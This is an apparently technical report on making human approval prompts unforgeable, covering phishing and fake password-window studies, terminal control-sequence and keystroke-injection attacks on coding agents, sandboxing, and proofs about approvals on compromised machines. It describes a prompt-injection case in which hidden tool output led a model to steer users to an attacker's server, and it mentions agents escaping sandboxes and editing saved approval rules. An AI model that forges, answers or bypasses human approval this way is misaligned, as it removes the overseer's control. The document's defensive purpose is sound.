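One man judged 18 of 19 sites correctly. He had seen a relative fall victim to a PayPal fraud, and he now checked a site by opening a second window, typing the address himself and comparing the two pages. This is roughly a manual version of a secure attention key, because he started the contact and the site he was checking could not influence where he went.

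The participants in that experiment were looking for fakes. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) studied people who were busy with something else. The researchers brought 67 customers of a bank that used secret images, nearly all of them students, to a Harvard classroom to do simple tasks on the bank's website, such as finding the date of the last statement. Twenty-eight logged in to their own accounts, and the rest played an invented customer.

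Software on the laptop altered the pages so that each of the last three logins looked more dangerous than the one before. In the first of the three, the browser's padlock and the "https" in the address disappeared. In the second, a notice that the bank was upgrading its "award winning" image feature replaced the customer's secret image. The notice contained a spelling mistake. In the third, a full-page browser warning about the site's security certificate appeared in place of the password page. The table gives the number of people who entered the password anyway. The totals shrink because the researchers left out anyone whose behaviour they could not confirm.

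| Sign of danger | All participants | Using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" missing | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Secret image missing | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The warning page stopped far more people than the missing image did. An obstacle may well work better than a missing cue, but Schechter and colleagues caution against comparing the signs because everyone saw them in the same order. People who reached the warning had already seen two other oddities.

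One participant said he had ignored the browser's warning during the last login because he then saw the right image. Bank of America had encouraged this reasoning by telling customers that if they recognised the image, they would know "for sure" that the site was genuine. But a relayed image also looks right, so a mark that people treat as proof can make them less safe.

The study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues is the closest to the situation in this section because it used imitations of operating-system windows. The researchers hired 504 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to review three online games for a dollar. The first two games were real. The researchers secretly ran the third site, which displayed a message that the game needed extra software, Microsoft's Silverlight on Windows or Apple's QuickTime on a Mac. A few seconds later, the page displayed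 a copy of the operating system's password prompt.

For ethical reasons, the researchers' server received only the number of characters typed, not the passwords. Afterwards they asked participants whether the password had been real. They asked anyone who said no to reveal what they had typed, so that admitting the truth would look like the safest choice to people who had entered a real password. Of the 504 participants, 95 (nearly one in five) said they had entered a real password for their computer.

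Of the 192 people shown copies of the UAC prompt, 57 (30%) entered a real password, compared with 17 of 93 (18%) for copies of a plainer Windows password window and 12 of 193 (6%) for the Mac versions. The researchers had put less work into the Mac versions and warn against concluding that Mac users are harder to fool. When they repeated one of the UAC versions with 199 new participants that July, 41 (21%) entered a real password, compared with 27% in the first run of that version. The difference could easily be chance.

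A genuine UAC prompt dims the whole screen, which is its most conspicuous feature. The most successful fake in the study did not dim the screen at all, because a web page can dim only its own area and the researchers thought a partly dark screen would look odd.

Many of the people who withheld their passwords had not recognized the fake either. Of 356 people the researchers asked for their reasons, 173 had suspected that the window was meant to steal their password, and 209 had worried that the software might harm their computer. About half said they hadn't known which password to enter.

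Participants who became suspicious often mentioned an empty username field or, on a Mac, an off-centre window. One used a macOS feature that spreads out all open windows and saw that the password window was part of the browser. An ordinary program on the computer need not give any of these clues. It can look up the username, as the ClickLock malware does, centre its window, and open it outside the browser. It can also darken the rest of the screen.

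### How realistic the experiments were

Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, liked the study of bank customers but thought it exaggerated people's carelessness. Volunteers in an experiment want to be helpful and to finish their task. The flyers had invited these volunteers to "help make online banking better", and refusing to log in meant failing the task. The study took place in a Harvard classroom, which carries some authority, and the risk rose in small steps, which people accept more readily than a large one. Patrick also suspected that the most careful customers had dropped out. Three had refused to sign the consent form because they worried about their banking data, and five more said they could not remember their login details, which may have been an excuse. He suggested hiding the login inside another task, such as drawing up an investment plan.

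Counting the dropouts would not make the secret image effective. If all eight had joined the group with their own accounts and refused to log in without the image, 23 of 33 people, or 70%, would still have entered their passwords. The small sample matters about as much, since the 95% confidence interval for 23 out of 25 runs from roughly 74% to 99%. The objections about helpfulness and authority are harder to quantify, and they make it unwise to treat 92% as the rate at home.

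Patrick also complained that nobody had checked whether the participants thought they were taking a risk. A reader who had reviewed the paper replied that the study had set out to show that people fail to see the risk, which seems right. Another reader argued that because images are cheap, a measure that saves even 8% of victims could be worth having.

In the study, people who played an invented customer ignored significantly more signs of danger than people whose own money was at stake, so experiments with pretend accounts probably make the public look more careless than it is. *Why Phishing Works* has the opposite bias, because its participants were told to look for fakes and probably did better than people paying a bill would.

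Bravo-Lillo and colleagues addressed several of Patrick's objections. Their participants used their own computers, risked their own passwords and believed that they were reviewing games. But the consent form named a university, so some people may have assumed that researchers wouldn't send them anywhere harmful. One wrote that he had thought the window was part of a psychology study. The count of genuine passwords also depends on what participants admitted. The paper cites data from criminals' own servers, where about 5% of the computers that displayed a fake virus scan went on to install the fake antivirus program. The trick and the population were different, but the figure suggests that rates outside experiments can be well below 20%. Even a 5% rate would give a forger many victims if thousands of people saw the window.

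All three experiments are more than a decade old, and the windows and browsers in them have changed, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to current systems. The basic finding still seems to hold, since the makers of the 2026 Mac malware still rely on imitation password windows.

### Whether a required key press avoids the problem

These results support the claim that a mark fails when people do not notice that it is missing. They also suggest that it can fail when people notice its absence but explain it away. The blog post *Security Indicators Are Largely Ignored* (2007) attributes this to inconsistency. PayPal had several different login pages, so a customer who didn't see the usual picture would assume that the page lacked the feature. The false upgrade notice in the bank experiment offered a similar explanation. A bigger or brighter mark might help people who overlook its absence,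 but not those who explain it away.

Supporters of the secure attention key can reply that it does not depend on the user noticing a fake. Someone who always presses Ctrl+Alt+Delete before typing a password will do so even in front of a perfect imitation of the login screen. Windows then takes over the screen, and the password goes to the real login program. Jakobsson and Siadati (2012) pursued the same property for logins more generally in *SpoofKiller*. In their scheme, the browser or operating system makes the user's login request lead to different results on genuine and spoofed pages, so the protection holds whether or not a fraudster has fooled the user.

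The reply is sound as long as users always press the key before typing a password, but the operating system can't fully enforce that habit. It can withhold the genuine prompt until the user presses the key, but it can't stop the user from typing a password into a fake window that doesn't require the key press. An attacker will therefore leave that step out, and the user must again notice that something is missing.

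Libonati, McCune and Reiter (2011), in *Usability Testing a Malware-Resistant Input Mechanism*, tested how well users keep up such a habit. For about four months, 85 students used one of five login methods for a university course page. One group had an ordinary password field, and the others used variants of Bumpy. Bumpy is designed for computers whose operating system may be malicious, but it demands much the same habit. In the basic version, the student typed @@ before the password to alert a protected component, then checked a separate display for the name of the site that would receive it. In the experiment, a small window on the page stood in for this display. Another version had the student type two digits from the display before the password. A third had no display and gave each site its own prefix, such as @ama@ for Amazon.

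After six weeks without attacks, the researchers began tampering with half of the login pages. Sometimes the @@ was already in the password field, as though the site had filled it in. Sometimes the display did not respond, or it named Duke University, a sports rival of the students' own university. The students knew attacks might come, and each password character they gave away reduced a possible prize of up to 150 dollars.

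Before the attacks began, students with the extra steps logged in successfully about as often as those without, and the steps added only seconds to each login. An average login took 4.4 seconds with the plain password field, 6.3 with a prefix for each site, 9.2 with @@ and the display, and 11.5 with the two digits.

Looking back on the study, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues concluded that no version was close to foolproof at protecting people, even with participants who expected attacks and had money at stake. Libonati and colleagues found that people were safer when they had to do something with an indicator than when they only had to look at it, which favours the key press over the picture. Warnings after a mistake helped only partly. The researchers also concluded that people without training struggle to tell an attack from ordinary software glitches and redesigns. For example, a user might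 think a password field with the @@ already filled in is an improvement to the software.

A required key press therefore relies less on users noticing something than a mark does, but the advantage depends on how consistently the system requires it. If Windows never accepted a password without Ctrl+Alt+Delete, a window that asked for a password without it would stand out. But Bravo-Lillo and colleagues mention that Microsoft's own email and messaging programs, Outlook and Lync, asked for the same password in ordinary windows, and that Windows did not tell people to refuse. They argue that an operating system should forbid programs to collect its login password in any window that others can copy.

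They also suggest combining the two methods, so that the user presses the key to see a secret image. Someone who is used to the image will be less willing to type a password before pressing the key, because only the key makes the image appear. If an attacker claims that the image is temporarily unavailable, the user can press the key to check. The researchers doubt that a laboratory could show whether this works, since the protection would come from a habit that takes a long time to form. A test would require releasing the system to the public and letting people come to rely on it first.

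## Approval prompts inside a terminal

Coding agents often ask for approval in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Browsers and operating systems can reserve part of the screen for their own prompts, but a terminal has no such area, so the agent's prompt appears among the output of the programs it is supposed to control.

### Two streams of characters

The first terminals were machines with a keyboard and a printer or screen, connected to a computer by a cable. Today a window imitates the machine, and a *pseudo-terminal*, a two-ended connection inside the operating system, replaces the cable. Programs send one stream of characters to the screen and receive another from the keyboard.

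A program started in a terminal normally inherits the terminal's input and output streams and passes them on to any program it starts. An agent that runs a test suite therefore shares its screen and keyboard with the test suite, unless its developers arrange otherwise. The window displays characters in the order they arrive, and nothing in the stream identifies the sender. If the agent and the test suite both write "Pay 500 euros to Alice? Yes / No", the window receives the same characters from each.

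The output stream also carries *control sequences*, strings of characters that the terminal acts on instead of displaying. Programs use them to change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen. Terminals can't ignore them all, because ordinary software depends on them. *Terminal Compatibility*, from the documentation of the popular command shell fish, lists some that the shell needs for basic functionality. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of common software weaknesses, warns that malicious input containing control sequences can create fake prompts.

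A trustworthy terminal prompt needs three properties:

- Other programs cannot draw a prompt that passes for it.
- Other programs cannot overwrite it or scroll it out of view.
- Other programs cannot type the answer.

Weng asks much the same of any channel people use to approve an agent's actions, and considers a terminal on a shared machine the weakest place to provide it.

### Filtering untrusted output

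An agent program can neutralise the control sequences in all text from other sources before it reaches the terminal. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) describes what could happen without this step. Trail of Bits, a security company, tested an early version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can use outside tools through a standard called MCP. Its researchers built a tool whose reply described the user's computers and included one sentence in white text on a white background. The user saw only a harmless description, but the language model also received the hidden sentence and advised the user to download Python packages from the attacker's server.

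Other sample replies moved the cursor back and wrote a reassuring security report over malicious instructions, or cleared the screen and added blank lines so that the text seemed to have scrolled away. The same techniques could alter an approval prompt. Trail of Bits recommends replacing the character that begins every control sequence with a harmless placeholder. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* recommends showing control characters as visible, encoded text whenever a program prints a model's response. The coding agent Crush adopted this approach for the content of tool calls, as Bagabas describes in *fix(tui): escape ANSI escape sequences and control characters in tool*.

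The filter has to cover all text that an outsider can influence, including short labels inside the prompt. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-35651 Detail* (2026) reports that several versions of the AI agent OpenClaw copied tool titles into approval prompts with their control sequences intact, so an attacker who chose a tool's title could change what the prompt displayed. Claude HUD, an add-on for Claude Code, had a similar flaw with the name of the current folder and the web address of a code branch, and Mondoo's *CVE 2026 47090* lists forged prompts among the possible effects. Claude Code itself was fixed in 2026 to stop control characters from background agents reaching the terminal, according to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*.

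Complete filtering prevents a program's output from overwriting a prompt. It also blocks one way for the output to answer a prompt, because some control sequences make the terminal send text back as if the user had typed it. But a program can still imitate a prompt with ordinary characters. Claude Code's prompt for a shell command has a title, a description, the command and a numbered or highlighted list of options, and a test program can print something very similar.

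A user who types "yes" beneath such a copy may send the word to the language model as an ordinary message. This does not approve an action in Claude Code, where, according to Anthropic, the program enforces the permission rules and the model cannot change them. The risk is greater with an agent that treats a typed "yes" in the conversation as permission.

Filtering doesn't prevent long plain text from pushing the important line out of view. In April 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's transcript to show multi-line commands in full when they begin with a comment, which Anthropic's *Changelog* describes as "closing a UI-spoofing vector". Anthropic reported that in October, the screen for recently blocked actions stopped allowing users to approve any action they couldn't read in full, even if the only obstacle was a terminal window that was too short.

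### A separate pseudo-terminal for commands

An agent program can keep the user's terminal for itself and create a second pseudo-terminal for the commands it runs. The program then receives each command's output and can filter it, choose where to display it, and hold it back while a prompt is open. This provides the second property for any command that uses only the pseudo-terminal it is given. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* states that Codex, the company's coding agent, runs commands through a tool based on a pseudo-terminal by default, except on Windows.

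The arrangement also helps against inserted keystrokes. Unix-like systems have long had an operation, TIOCSTI, that lets a program insert characters into its own terminal's input as if someone had typed them. A program that shares the agent's terminal could wait for a genuine prompt and insert the answer. If the program has its own pseudo-terminal, the inserted characters arrive there, and the agent program can ignore them.

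Inserted keystrokes have also defeated other kinds of confinement. In *Reconsider possibility to disable icotl TIOCSTI*, Brand (2022) asked Linux developers for a way to turn the function off. He cited escapes from Flatpak and Snap, which confine Linux applications, and security problems in *su* and *runuser*, which run programs under another user's account. A confined program can insert a command into a terminal it shares with an unconfined program, which then reads and runs the command.

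Since version 6.2, Linux has allowed system builders to disable the function, as Böck (2023) noted in *TTY pushback vulnerabilities / TIOCSTI*. He added that very few applications, if any, seemed to use it. The description of the Linux setting, *Allow legacy TIOCSTI usage*, calls the function a dangerous legacy operation. *TIOCSTI is a kernel problem* mentions one remaining use, BRLTTY, which passes input from braille devices to the terminal. BRLTTY can continue to work because Linux still lets programs with sufficient administrative privileges use the function. Disabling the function helps only with the third property and doesn't affect programs that generate key presses through the graphical desktop.

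The developers of *sudo*, a command that runs other commands with different privileges, chose to run those commands in a separate pseudo-terminal. In *use_pty option is broken*, its maintainer wrote that he wanted to avoid the security problems of running a command as another user on the same terminal. The change took years, partly because background processes died when the extra pseudo-terminal closed, according to Miller (2018) in *Are `su user' and/or `sudo -u user sh' considered dangerous?*. Sudo made it the default in version 1.9.14, released in 2023.

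The separate pseudo-terminal also prevents a leftover program from keeping access to the user's terminal after the main command ends (Datadog, *Ensure Only Users Logged In To Real tty Can Execute Sudo*). Red Hat declined a request to adopt the new default in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 (Red Hat, *Please consider enabling option use_pty by default (security)*).

A program can still bypass its own pseudo-terminal. On Linux and macOS, a terminal appears in the file system as a file that belongs to the logged-in user. Another program running under the same account can usually open that file and write directly to the user's screen without passing through the agent program's filter.

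### Another account or a sandbox

Blocking that detour requires a boundary that the operating system enforces. If the agent's commands run under another user account, they normally can't open the user's terminal or change the agent program's files. A *sandbox* can impose similar limits on programs under the same account by restricting which files, network addresses and other programs they can reach. Either boundary can protect all three properties by keeping commands from interfering directly with the prompt, provided that the commands don't inherit the user's terminal and the agent program still filters the text it passes on. The problems with *su* and Flatpak arose because programs on both sides of the boundary shared a terminal.

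A boundary can also protect saved answers. When a user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code stores a rule in a settings file. A malicious program that can edit this file can approve its own future commands without forging a prompt or typing an answer. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks commands from changing the tool's settings. Codex similarly makes its configuration folder inside the project read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

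The two companies' documentation describes different defaults for agents running on the user's own computer.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | On by default, typically with no network access and with writing limited to the project | Off by default |
| Native Windows | Has a Windows sandbox, which gives commands a separate desktop by default | Runs commands without a sandbox |
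| Who answers approval requests | The user by default, or optionally a reviewing AI agent | The user in Manual mode, or a classifier in auto mode |
| Command that needs to leave the sandbox | Requires approval in the standard setup | Displays a prompt labelled "unsandboxed" in Manual mode, unless a saved rule already allows the command |

Unlike the secure desktop, which isolates the prompt, Codex's Windows sandbox isolates the command on a separate desktop. This makes it much harder for the command to cover an approval window or press its buttons.

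Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Local MCP servers, the command that fills the status line, and *hooks* (commands that run automatically at set points) run outside it with the user's full access. A malicious local MCP server could therefore write directly to the terminal. Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine to confine these programs too. That protects the rest of the computer, but it leaves the approval prompt inside the same boundary as the programs it has to be protected from. A separate boundary between the agent program and its commands is still needed.

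A sandboxed command can escape through other applications. On a Mac, programs can control one another through messages called Apple Events, which Claude Code's sandbox blocks by default. If the user allows them, sandboxed commands can start other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt. A command that can reach the control connection of Docker, a program that manages containers, effectively has access to the whole computer. Settings that seem minor can thus undo the separation between a command and the prompt.

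Sandboxes also reduce the number of permission prompts, because an agent can run harmless commands inside one without asking. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut these prompts by 84%. This leaves fewer genuine prompts for a fake to blend in with.

### Moving the prompt to another window

An agent can also display its approval prompts outside the terminal. According to OpenAI's glossary, Codex has a component called the app server that can pass approvals to other programs for display. Such a program can show the prompt in its own window.

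A separate window is arguably enough because a command can fill the terminal with text, move its cursor and insert keystrokes into its input, but none of this affects another window. If an attacker controls only text, such as a web page or a tool's title, the window can supply all three properties, provided that it displays untrusted text without interpreting any formatting and the user knows that real approval prompts never appear in the terminal.

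Coding agents run programs, often under the user's own account. Like other malware in that account, a malicious program run by the agent can often imitate the approval window or click its Approve button, and it may be able to edit the saved rules so that no prompt appears.

The objection holds for an agent that runs commands without a sandbox. In that case, a separate window still protects against planted text, but not against a malicious program. The objection is weaker when a sandbox keeps commands away from the desktop, the agent program and its settings. The two measures work well together because the sandbox blocks direct access to the window, and the window separates the prompt from the text that the sandbox has to let out.

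Running commands on a second machine separates them more strongly from the approval prompt. Codex's terminal interface can connect to an app server on another computer, according to OpenAI's *Command line options*. Commands on the remote computer then have no direct access to the user's screen or keyboard, although the interface still has to filter the text it receives. But the app server that waits for the user's answer also runs on the remote computer, so a malicious program that takes control of the server can carry out the action without an answer. Moving the prompt to a phone leaves the same weakness if the attacker can still reach the component that enforces the decision. Kodathala and colleagues' design avoids this by using a separate gateway.

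## What is needed when the whole machine may be compromised

Secure attention keys, secure desktops and sandboxes all depend on an operating system that still works as designed. In the scenario considered here, the attacker has full control of the customer's laptop and its network connection, but the bank's servers are uncompromised and the customer is honest. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should assume the attacker has this much control when an AI agent runs on the machine. Agents have already escaped from misconfigured sandboxes, and language models can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. The title stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning a human approval that an agent cannot take over.

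### Why the laptop can imitate the customer

Under three premises, no approval procedure can work on such a laptop:

1. Everything the customer sees passes through the laptop.
2. Everything the customer sends to the bank passes through the laptop.
3. The customer starts with no secret that the attacker lacks.

Suppose the bank has a procedure for setting up approvals and then approving payments. However elaborate it is, an honest customer must be able to complete it, so it has to specify what the customer sends in response to what they see. The attacker's software can follow the same instructions. It simulates a customer, gives the simulation every message the bank meant for the real one, has it agree to pay a stranger 5,000 euros, and sends its replies to the bank.

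The first premise lets the software intercept the bank's messages, so the real customer sees no prompt, genuine or spoofed. The second lets the software reply in the customer's name, and the third means the real customer could not have given a better reply. The bank receives exactly what it would receive from a customer who had agreed, so it must either accept the payment or turn away genuine customers too.

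Breckenridge and colleagues prove this. It holds even for a customer who could compute digital signatures in their head, because the attacker's software can also compute them and register its own key with the bank in the customer's place.

### Adding a trusted device

The proof adapts work by Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015), who asked in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* when a person can communicate securely with a server through a compromised computer. Their model adds a trusted device, which can be anything from a sheet of paper to a card reader with its own keypad. The attacker controls all messages to and from the computer but cannot read or forge those that pass directly between the device and either the person or the server. The person can compare values, combine them and make up random ones, but cannot do cryptography.

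If nothing passes directly between the person and the device, the device doesn't help. Its messages reach the person only through the compromised computer, so it might as well be part of the server, and the attacker can imitate the person as before.

A direct link between the person and the device can be enough even if it works in only one direction. Basin and colleagues prove that a person who starts with no secrets can have a secure channel to the server in exactly two cases. In the first, the device can show things to the person, and the person has some route to the server. In the second, the person can enter things into the device, and the device has some route to the server. In both cases, the route to the server may run through the compromised computer.

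A device with a screen and no keys can therefore protect a payment. One of their protocols, applied to Alice's 500 euros, works as follows.

1. The customer types the payment into the laptop, which passes it to the device.
2. The device displays the payment and a code, which it computes from the payment and a key it shares with the bank.
3. The customer checks that the displayed payment is the one they typed, then copies the code into the laptop.
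4. The laptop sends the payment and the code to the bank, which recomputes the code with its own copy of the key.

If the laptop gives the device a different payment, the customer sees the difference and does not copy the code. If the laptop changes the payment afterwards, the code no longer matches. The attacker can still read the payment, and to send the bank an arbitrary message that the attacker cannot read, the customer would have to enter it into the device. Basin and colleagues checked their protocols with Tamarin, a program that proves security properties for any number of simultaneous sessions.

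### Four channel labels and approval-binding

Basin and colleagues assume that the device's direct links are fully secure, and they let the device and the server share a key from the start. Many real devices don't meet these conditions. Other apps may be able to read a phone's screen, for example, and an attacker may already control the laptop when the customer registers the phone. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore start without shared keys and label each of the device's channels separately. Their distinctions are close to those in Maurer and Schmid's 1994 paper *A Calculus for Secure Channel Establishment in Open Networks*, which presents a method for comparing protocols. Basin and colleagues took their notation from that paper.

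| Label | Can the attacker read messages? | Can the attacker forge messages? |
|---|---|---|
| ins (insecure) | Yes | Yes |
| auth (authentic) | Yes | No |
| conf (confidential) | No | Yes, by inserting its own |
| sec (secure) | No | No |

The attacker can delay or discard messages on every channel, so no protocol in this model can guarantee that an approved payment goes through.

An approval protocol gives the bank a verification key *vk* during enrolment and a proof *π* during approval of a message *m*, such as a payment. The function Verify(*vk*, *m*, *π*) returns 1 if the proof is valid for that message and 0 otherwise. The protocol is *complete* if the bank accepts whenever the person agrees and nobody interferes. It is *approval-binding* if an attacker can produce a message *m*\* and proof *π*\* with Verify(*vk*, *m*\*, *π*\*) = 1 only if the person received a request for *m*\* and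 agreed to it.

This must hold even if the attacker controls the laptop during enrolment and starts any number of approvals for payments it chooses. The definition also lets the attacker decide which requests the person agrees to, so it assumes nothing about the person's judgement. The definition doesn't rule out reuse of a valid proof, so the bank has to put a nonce in the message.

### The channel theorem

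Write T for the trusted device, H for the human and S for the service, here the bank. Let ℓ(T→H) be the label of the channel from the device to the human, and similarly for the other directions. Any of these channels may also be missing. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a complete, approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- (i) ℓ(T→H) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(H→T) ∈ {auth, sec}
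- (ii) ℓ(S→T) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(T→S) ∈ {auth, sec}

The device must be able to show the person information that the attacker cannot read, or receive input from the person that the attacker cannot forge. It must also be able to receive messages from the service that the attacker cannot read, or send the service messages that the attacker cannot forge.

Both conditions are necessary because imitation works if either fails. If the attacker can read everything the device shows the customer and forge everything the customer enters, the laptop can connect a simulated customer to the real device. If the weakness is between the device and the bank, the laptop can simulate the device as well. The bank then enrols the simulated device's key, however well the real device was built.

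Breckenridge and colleagues show that the two conditions are sufficient by giving a working protocol for each alternative, two for enrolment and two for approval. Either enrolment protocol works with either approval protocol. The proofs are symbolic, meaning they assume that signatures cannot be forged and fresh random values cannot be guessed, and they do not calculate an attacker's odds.

### Enrolling the device

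If the device has an authentic channel to the bank, enrolment takes one message. The device creates a key pair and sends the public key to the bank, which stores it. An attestation can authenticate this message over an ordinary internet connection, because it gives the bank evidence that a genuine device created the key.

With only a confidential channel from the bank to the device, enrolment takes three steps.

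1. The bank creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the private one to the device over the confidential channel.
2. The device creates its own permanent pair, signs the new public key with the temporary private key, and sends the public key and the signature to the bank through the laptop.
3. The bank accepts the public key if the signature matches the temporary pair.

An attacker can insert its own temporary keys on the confidential channel, and the device will sign with those too. This achieves nothing, because the bank checks the signature only against the pair of keys it created.

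The bank also needs to know that the device belongs to this customer. Breckenridge and colleagues assume this as part of the setup. For example, the customer could enrol the device during a session that the bank authenticated before the attacker took over the laptop.

### Approval by message

This protocol suits a device with a keypad that the laptop's software cannot operate. The bank could give each payment a number to prevent reuse.

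1. The bank sends "Payment 17: 500 euros to Alice" to the laptop, which displays it.
2. If the customer agrees, they type the same payment into the device.
3. The device signs what the customer typed and sends the signature to the bank through the laptop.
4. The bank checks the signature against the pending payment.

Suppose the laptop displays "Payment 17: 500 euros to Alice" while the pending payment is 5,000 euros to a stranger. The customer types the displayed text into the signing device, the device signs it, and the bank finds that the signature does not match the pending payment. The attack fails even though the customer could not tell that the prompt was false.

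The protection depends on the customer knowing the correct payment details. If the laptop displays the stranger's account number as Alice's and the customer types it into the device, the bank receives a valid approval for a payment to the stranger. Approval-binding still holds, since the customer approved a payment to that account. To catch the substitution, they would need Alice's number from another source, such as a paper invoice.

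### Approval by code

A device without keys can use the second protocol, provided that it has a display the attacker cannot read.

1. The bank sends the payment to the device through the laptop.
2. The device creates a fresh code, records it together with the payment, and displays both.
3. If the customer agrees, they type the payment and the code into the laptop, which forwards them to the device.
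4. The device checks them against its record and signs the payment. The signature goes to the bank through the laptop.

If the laptop sends the device a payment of 5,000 euros to a stranger, the device displays that payment with its code. The customer refuses to type the code, and the attacker cannot read it. The attacker may also be able to insert a false message on the display, such as "500 euros to Alice" with an invented code. If the customer believes the message and types the invented code, the device signs nothing because it has no record of that code. The proof assumes that the attacker cannot guess the real code, so short codes need a separate calculation.

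The proof also assumes that the attacker can replace the payment and the code only together, as a single message. On a real screen, a program might cover the stranger's name with "Alice" and leave the genuine code visible, much like the clickjacking attack on PayPal's payment window. The customer would then type a code that approves the payment to the stranger. Breckenridge and colleagues count a private display as confidential even if other software can draw over it, so a designer who relies on codes would also have to prevent partial covering.

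### Why a confirm button needs an authentic display

In both approval protocols, an attacker can show the customer a false prompt but can't use it to get a false payment approved, so the customer doesn't always need to be able to authenticate the prompt. In the first protocol, the customer specifies the payment by typing it, and in the second, a secret code links the customer's answer to the payment.

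A button press sends one bit, meaning yes, without specifying a payment, and the device signs whatever payment it has received. A security key with a button and no screen therefore has the same weakness as a passkey. A compromised laptop can display "500 euros to Alice" while the user's genuine press makes the key sign a payment to a stranger. Breckenridge and colleagues label the channel from the person to such a key as insecure for this reason.

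An authentic display solves the problem by letting the customer see what the device is about to sign. Together, the display and the button work like an authentic channel for messages of any length. The table shows which combinations satisfy the condition between the person and the device.

| The attacker can... | No protected input | Protected button | Protected keypad |
|---|---|---|---|
| read and imitate the display | No | No | Yes |
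| imitate the display but not read it | Yes, with a code | Yes, with a code | Yes |
| read the display but not imitate it | No | Yes | Yes |
| neither read nor imitate the display | Yes, with a code | Yes | Yes |

An authentic display is therefore necessary when the person can answer only by pressing a button. The third row shows that it is not enough, because an attacker who can read the display and forge the answer can use the laptop to approve the request without the customer.

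Gobioff, Smith and colleagues reached much the same conclusion informally in *Smart Cards in Hostile Environments* (1996). They considered a shopper who puts a smart card into a dishonest merchant's terminal. The terminal displays $10 for a watch battery but charges the card $1,000 for a gold watch, and a card without a screen cannot warn its owner. They argued that trusted output from the card plus one trusted bit from the shopper is equivalent to general trusted input. The card repeats what it has received, and if that is wrong, the shopper can send the one bit by pulling the card out of the terminal.

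They also described how a card with a private display lets a shopper enter a PIN through a hostile terminal. The card displays random digits, and the shopper presses the terminal's keys to raise or lower each digit until the PIN appears. The terminal receives only the key presses, which don't reveal the PIN without the starting digits. The method fails if someone can both watch the display and record the presses.

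### If the customer has memorised a password

A password gives the customer a secret, which contradicts the third premise. The attacker can no longer approve a payment while the customer is away, as long as the customer set up the password somewhere safe and has never typed it on this laptop.

The protection ends with the first use, because the password passes through the laptop and the attacker can then use it for later payments. Even the first payment is at risk, since the same password approves any payment. When the customer types it to send 500 euros to Alice, the laptop can submit it with an order for 5,000 euros to a stranger.

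Basin and colleagues prove that secrets can work if people use each one only once and each has a definite meaning. If a person and a server share two secret random values, *x* and *y*, the person can communicate *y* securely by sending *x*. The researchers consider such protocols of little practical interest because people would normally read a value like *x* from a sheet of codes.

In principle, the customer could memorise a secret and use it to compute a different answer for each payment. Gobioff and colleagues thought that most people could not carry out the encryption and signature methods of their time in their heads. Boldyreva, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Human Computing for Handling Strong Corruptions in Authenticated Key Exchange*, designed login protocols around functions simple enough for people to compute. With these protocols, after someone logs in from a fully compromised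 computer, their past and future sessions on uncompromised computers stay secure. This improves on a password, but the guarantee does not cover the session on the compromised computer, where the false payment would take place.

### If the customer has a printed list of codes

A sheet of paper can be a trusted device, as Basin and colleagues use the term, because the customer can read it without the laptop. Its value depends on what each code on it means.

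In *code voting*, the election authority prints a different random code beside each candidate's name and sends every voter a different sheet. The voter types the chosen candidate's code into their computer. An attacker who controls the computer sees the code but can't tell which candidate it belongs to, and can't replace it with a vote for someone else without knowing another code on the sheet. The method also works for messages to a person. In another example from Basin and colleagues, a patient writes a random code word beside each possible result of a medical test and posts the form to the laboratory with the sample. The laboratory sends back the code word for the result, which the patient's computer can neither interpret nor exchange for another valid one.

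Both examples involve a few choices known in advance, but a bank cannot print a code for every combination of amount and payee. If it instead prints a list of single-use codes that work for any payment, the laptop can take the code the customer typed to pay Alice and use it to pay the stranger.

After criminals attacked high-value bank accounts in the High Roller campaign, ENISA (2012), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, advised banks to assume that their customers' PCs were infected. In *“High Roller” online bank robberies reveal security gaps*, published in Global Security Mag, the agency warned that many systems with one-time codes or card readers relied on the PC being uninfected. It recommended that banks check the amount and destination of certain payments with the customer through a trusted channel on a trusted device.

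Checks that rely on paper also require trust in how the paper is produced. An ordinance from Switzerland's Federal Chancellery (2022) requires online voting systems to give voters a way to find out whether their own device has manipulated their vote. The ordinance makes the soundness of this check depend partly on how the authorities generate and print the voting papers. Someone who copied the codes at the printer could defeat the check without touching the voter's computer.

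### If the attacker controls only part of the machine

The theorem is about which components the attacker controls, so the trusted device need not be a separate object. Breckenridge and colleagues allow it to be secure hardware inside the laptop. If the operating system is not compromised, it can serve as the trusted device against an ordinary malicious program. A secure desktop supplies the display and the protected input, so the condition between the person and the device can hold on a single computer.

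The condition between the device and the bank is harder to meet because the bank must judge the laptop remotely. Breckenridge and colleagues count only the channel properties the bank can verify. Even if an operating system protects its prompts perfectly, the bank must treat the channel as insecure unless it has evidence of that protection. If ordinary software on the laptop can copy the signing key, protecting the screen will not help.

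One of the designs that Kodathala and colleagues compared, a trusted approval window on the agent's own computer, loses a required property if the attacker compromises that computer.

For actions on the laptop itself, such as deleting a file, even requiring approval on a phone does not help if the attacker can act without it. Breckenridge and colleagues say protecting local resources requires a local service isolated from the agent. For example, a separate computer could hold the files and delete them only when given a valid proof.

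### If the customer hands approval to the agent

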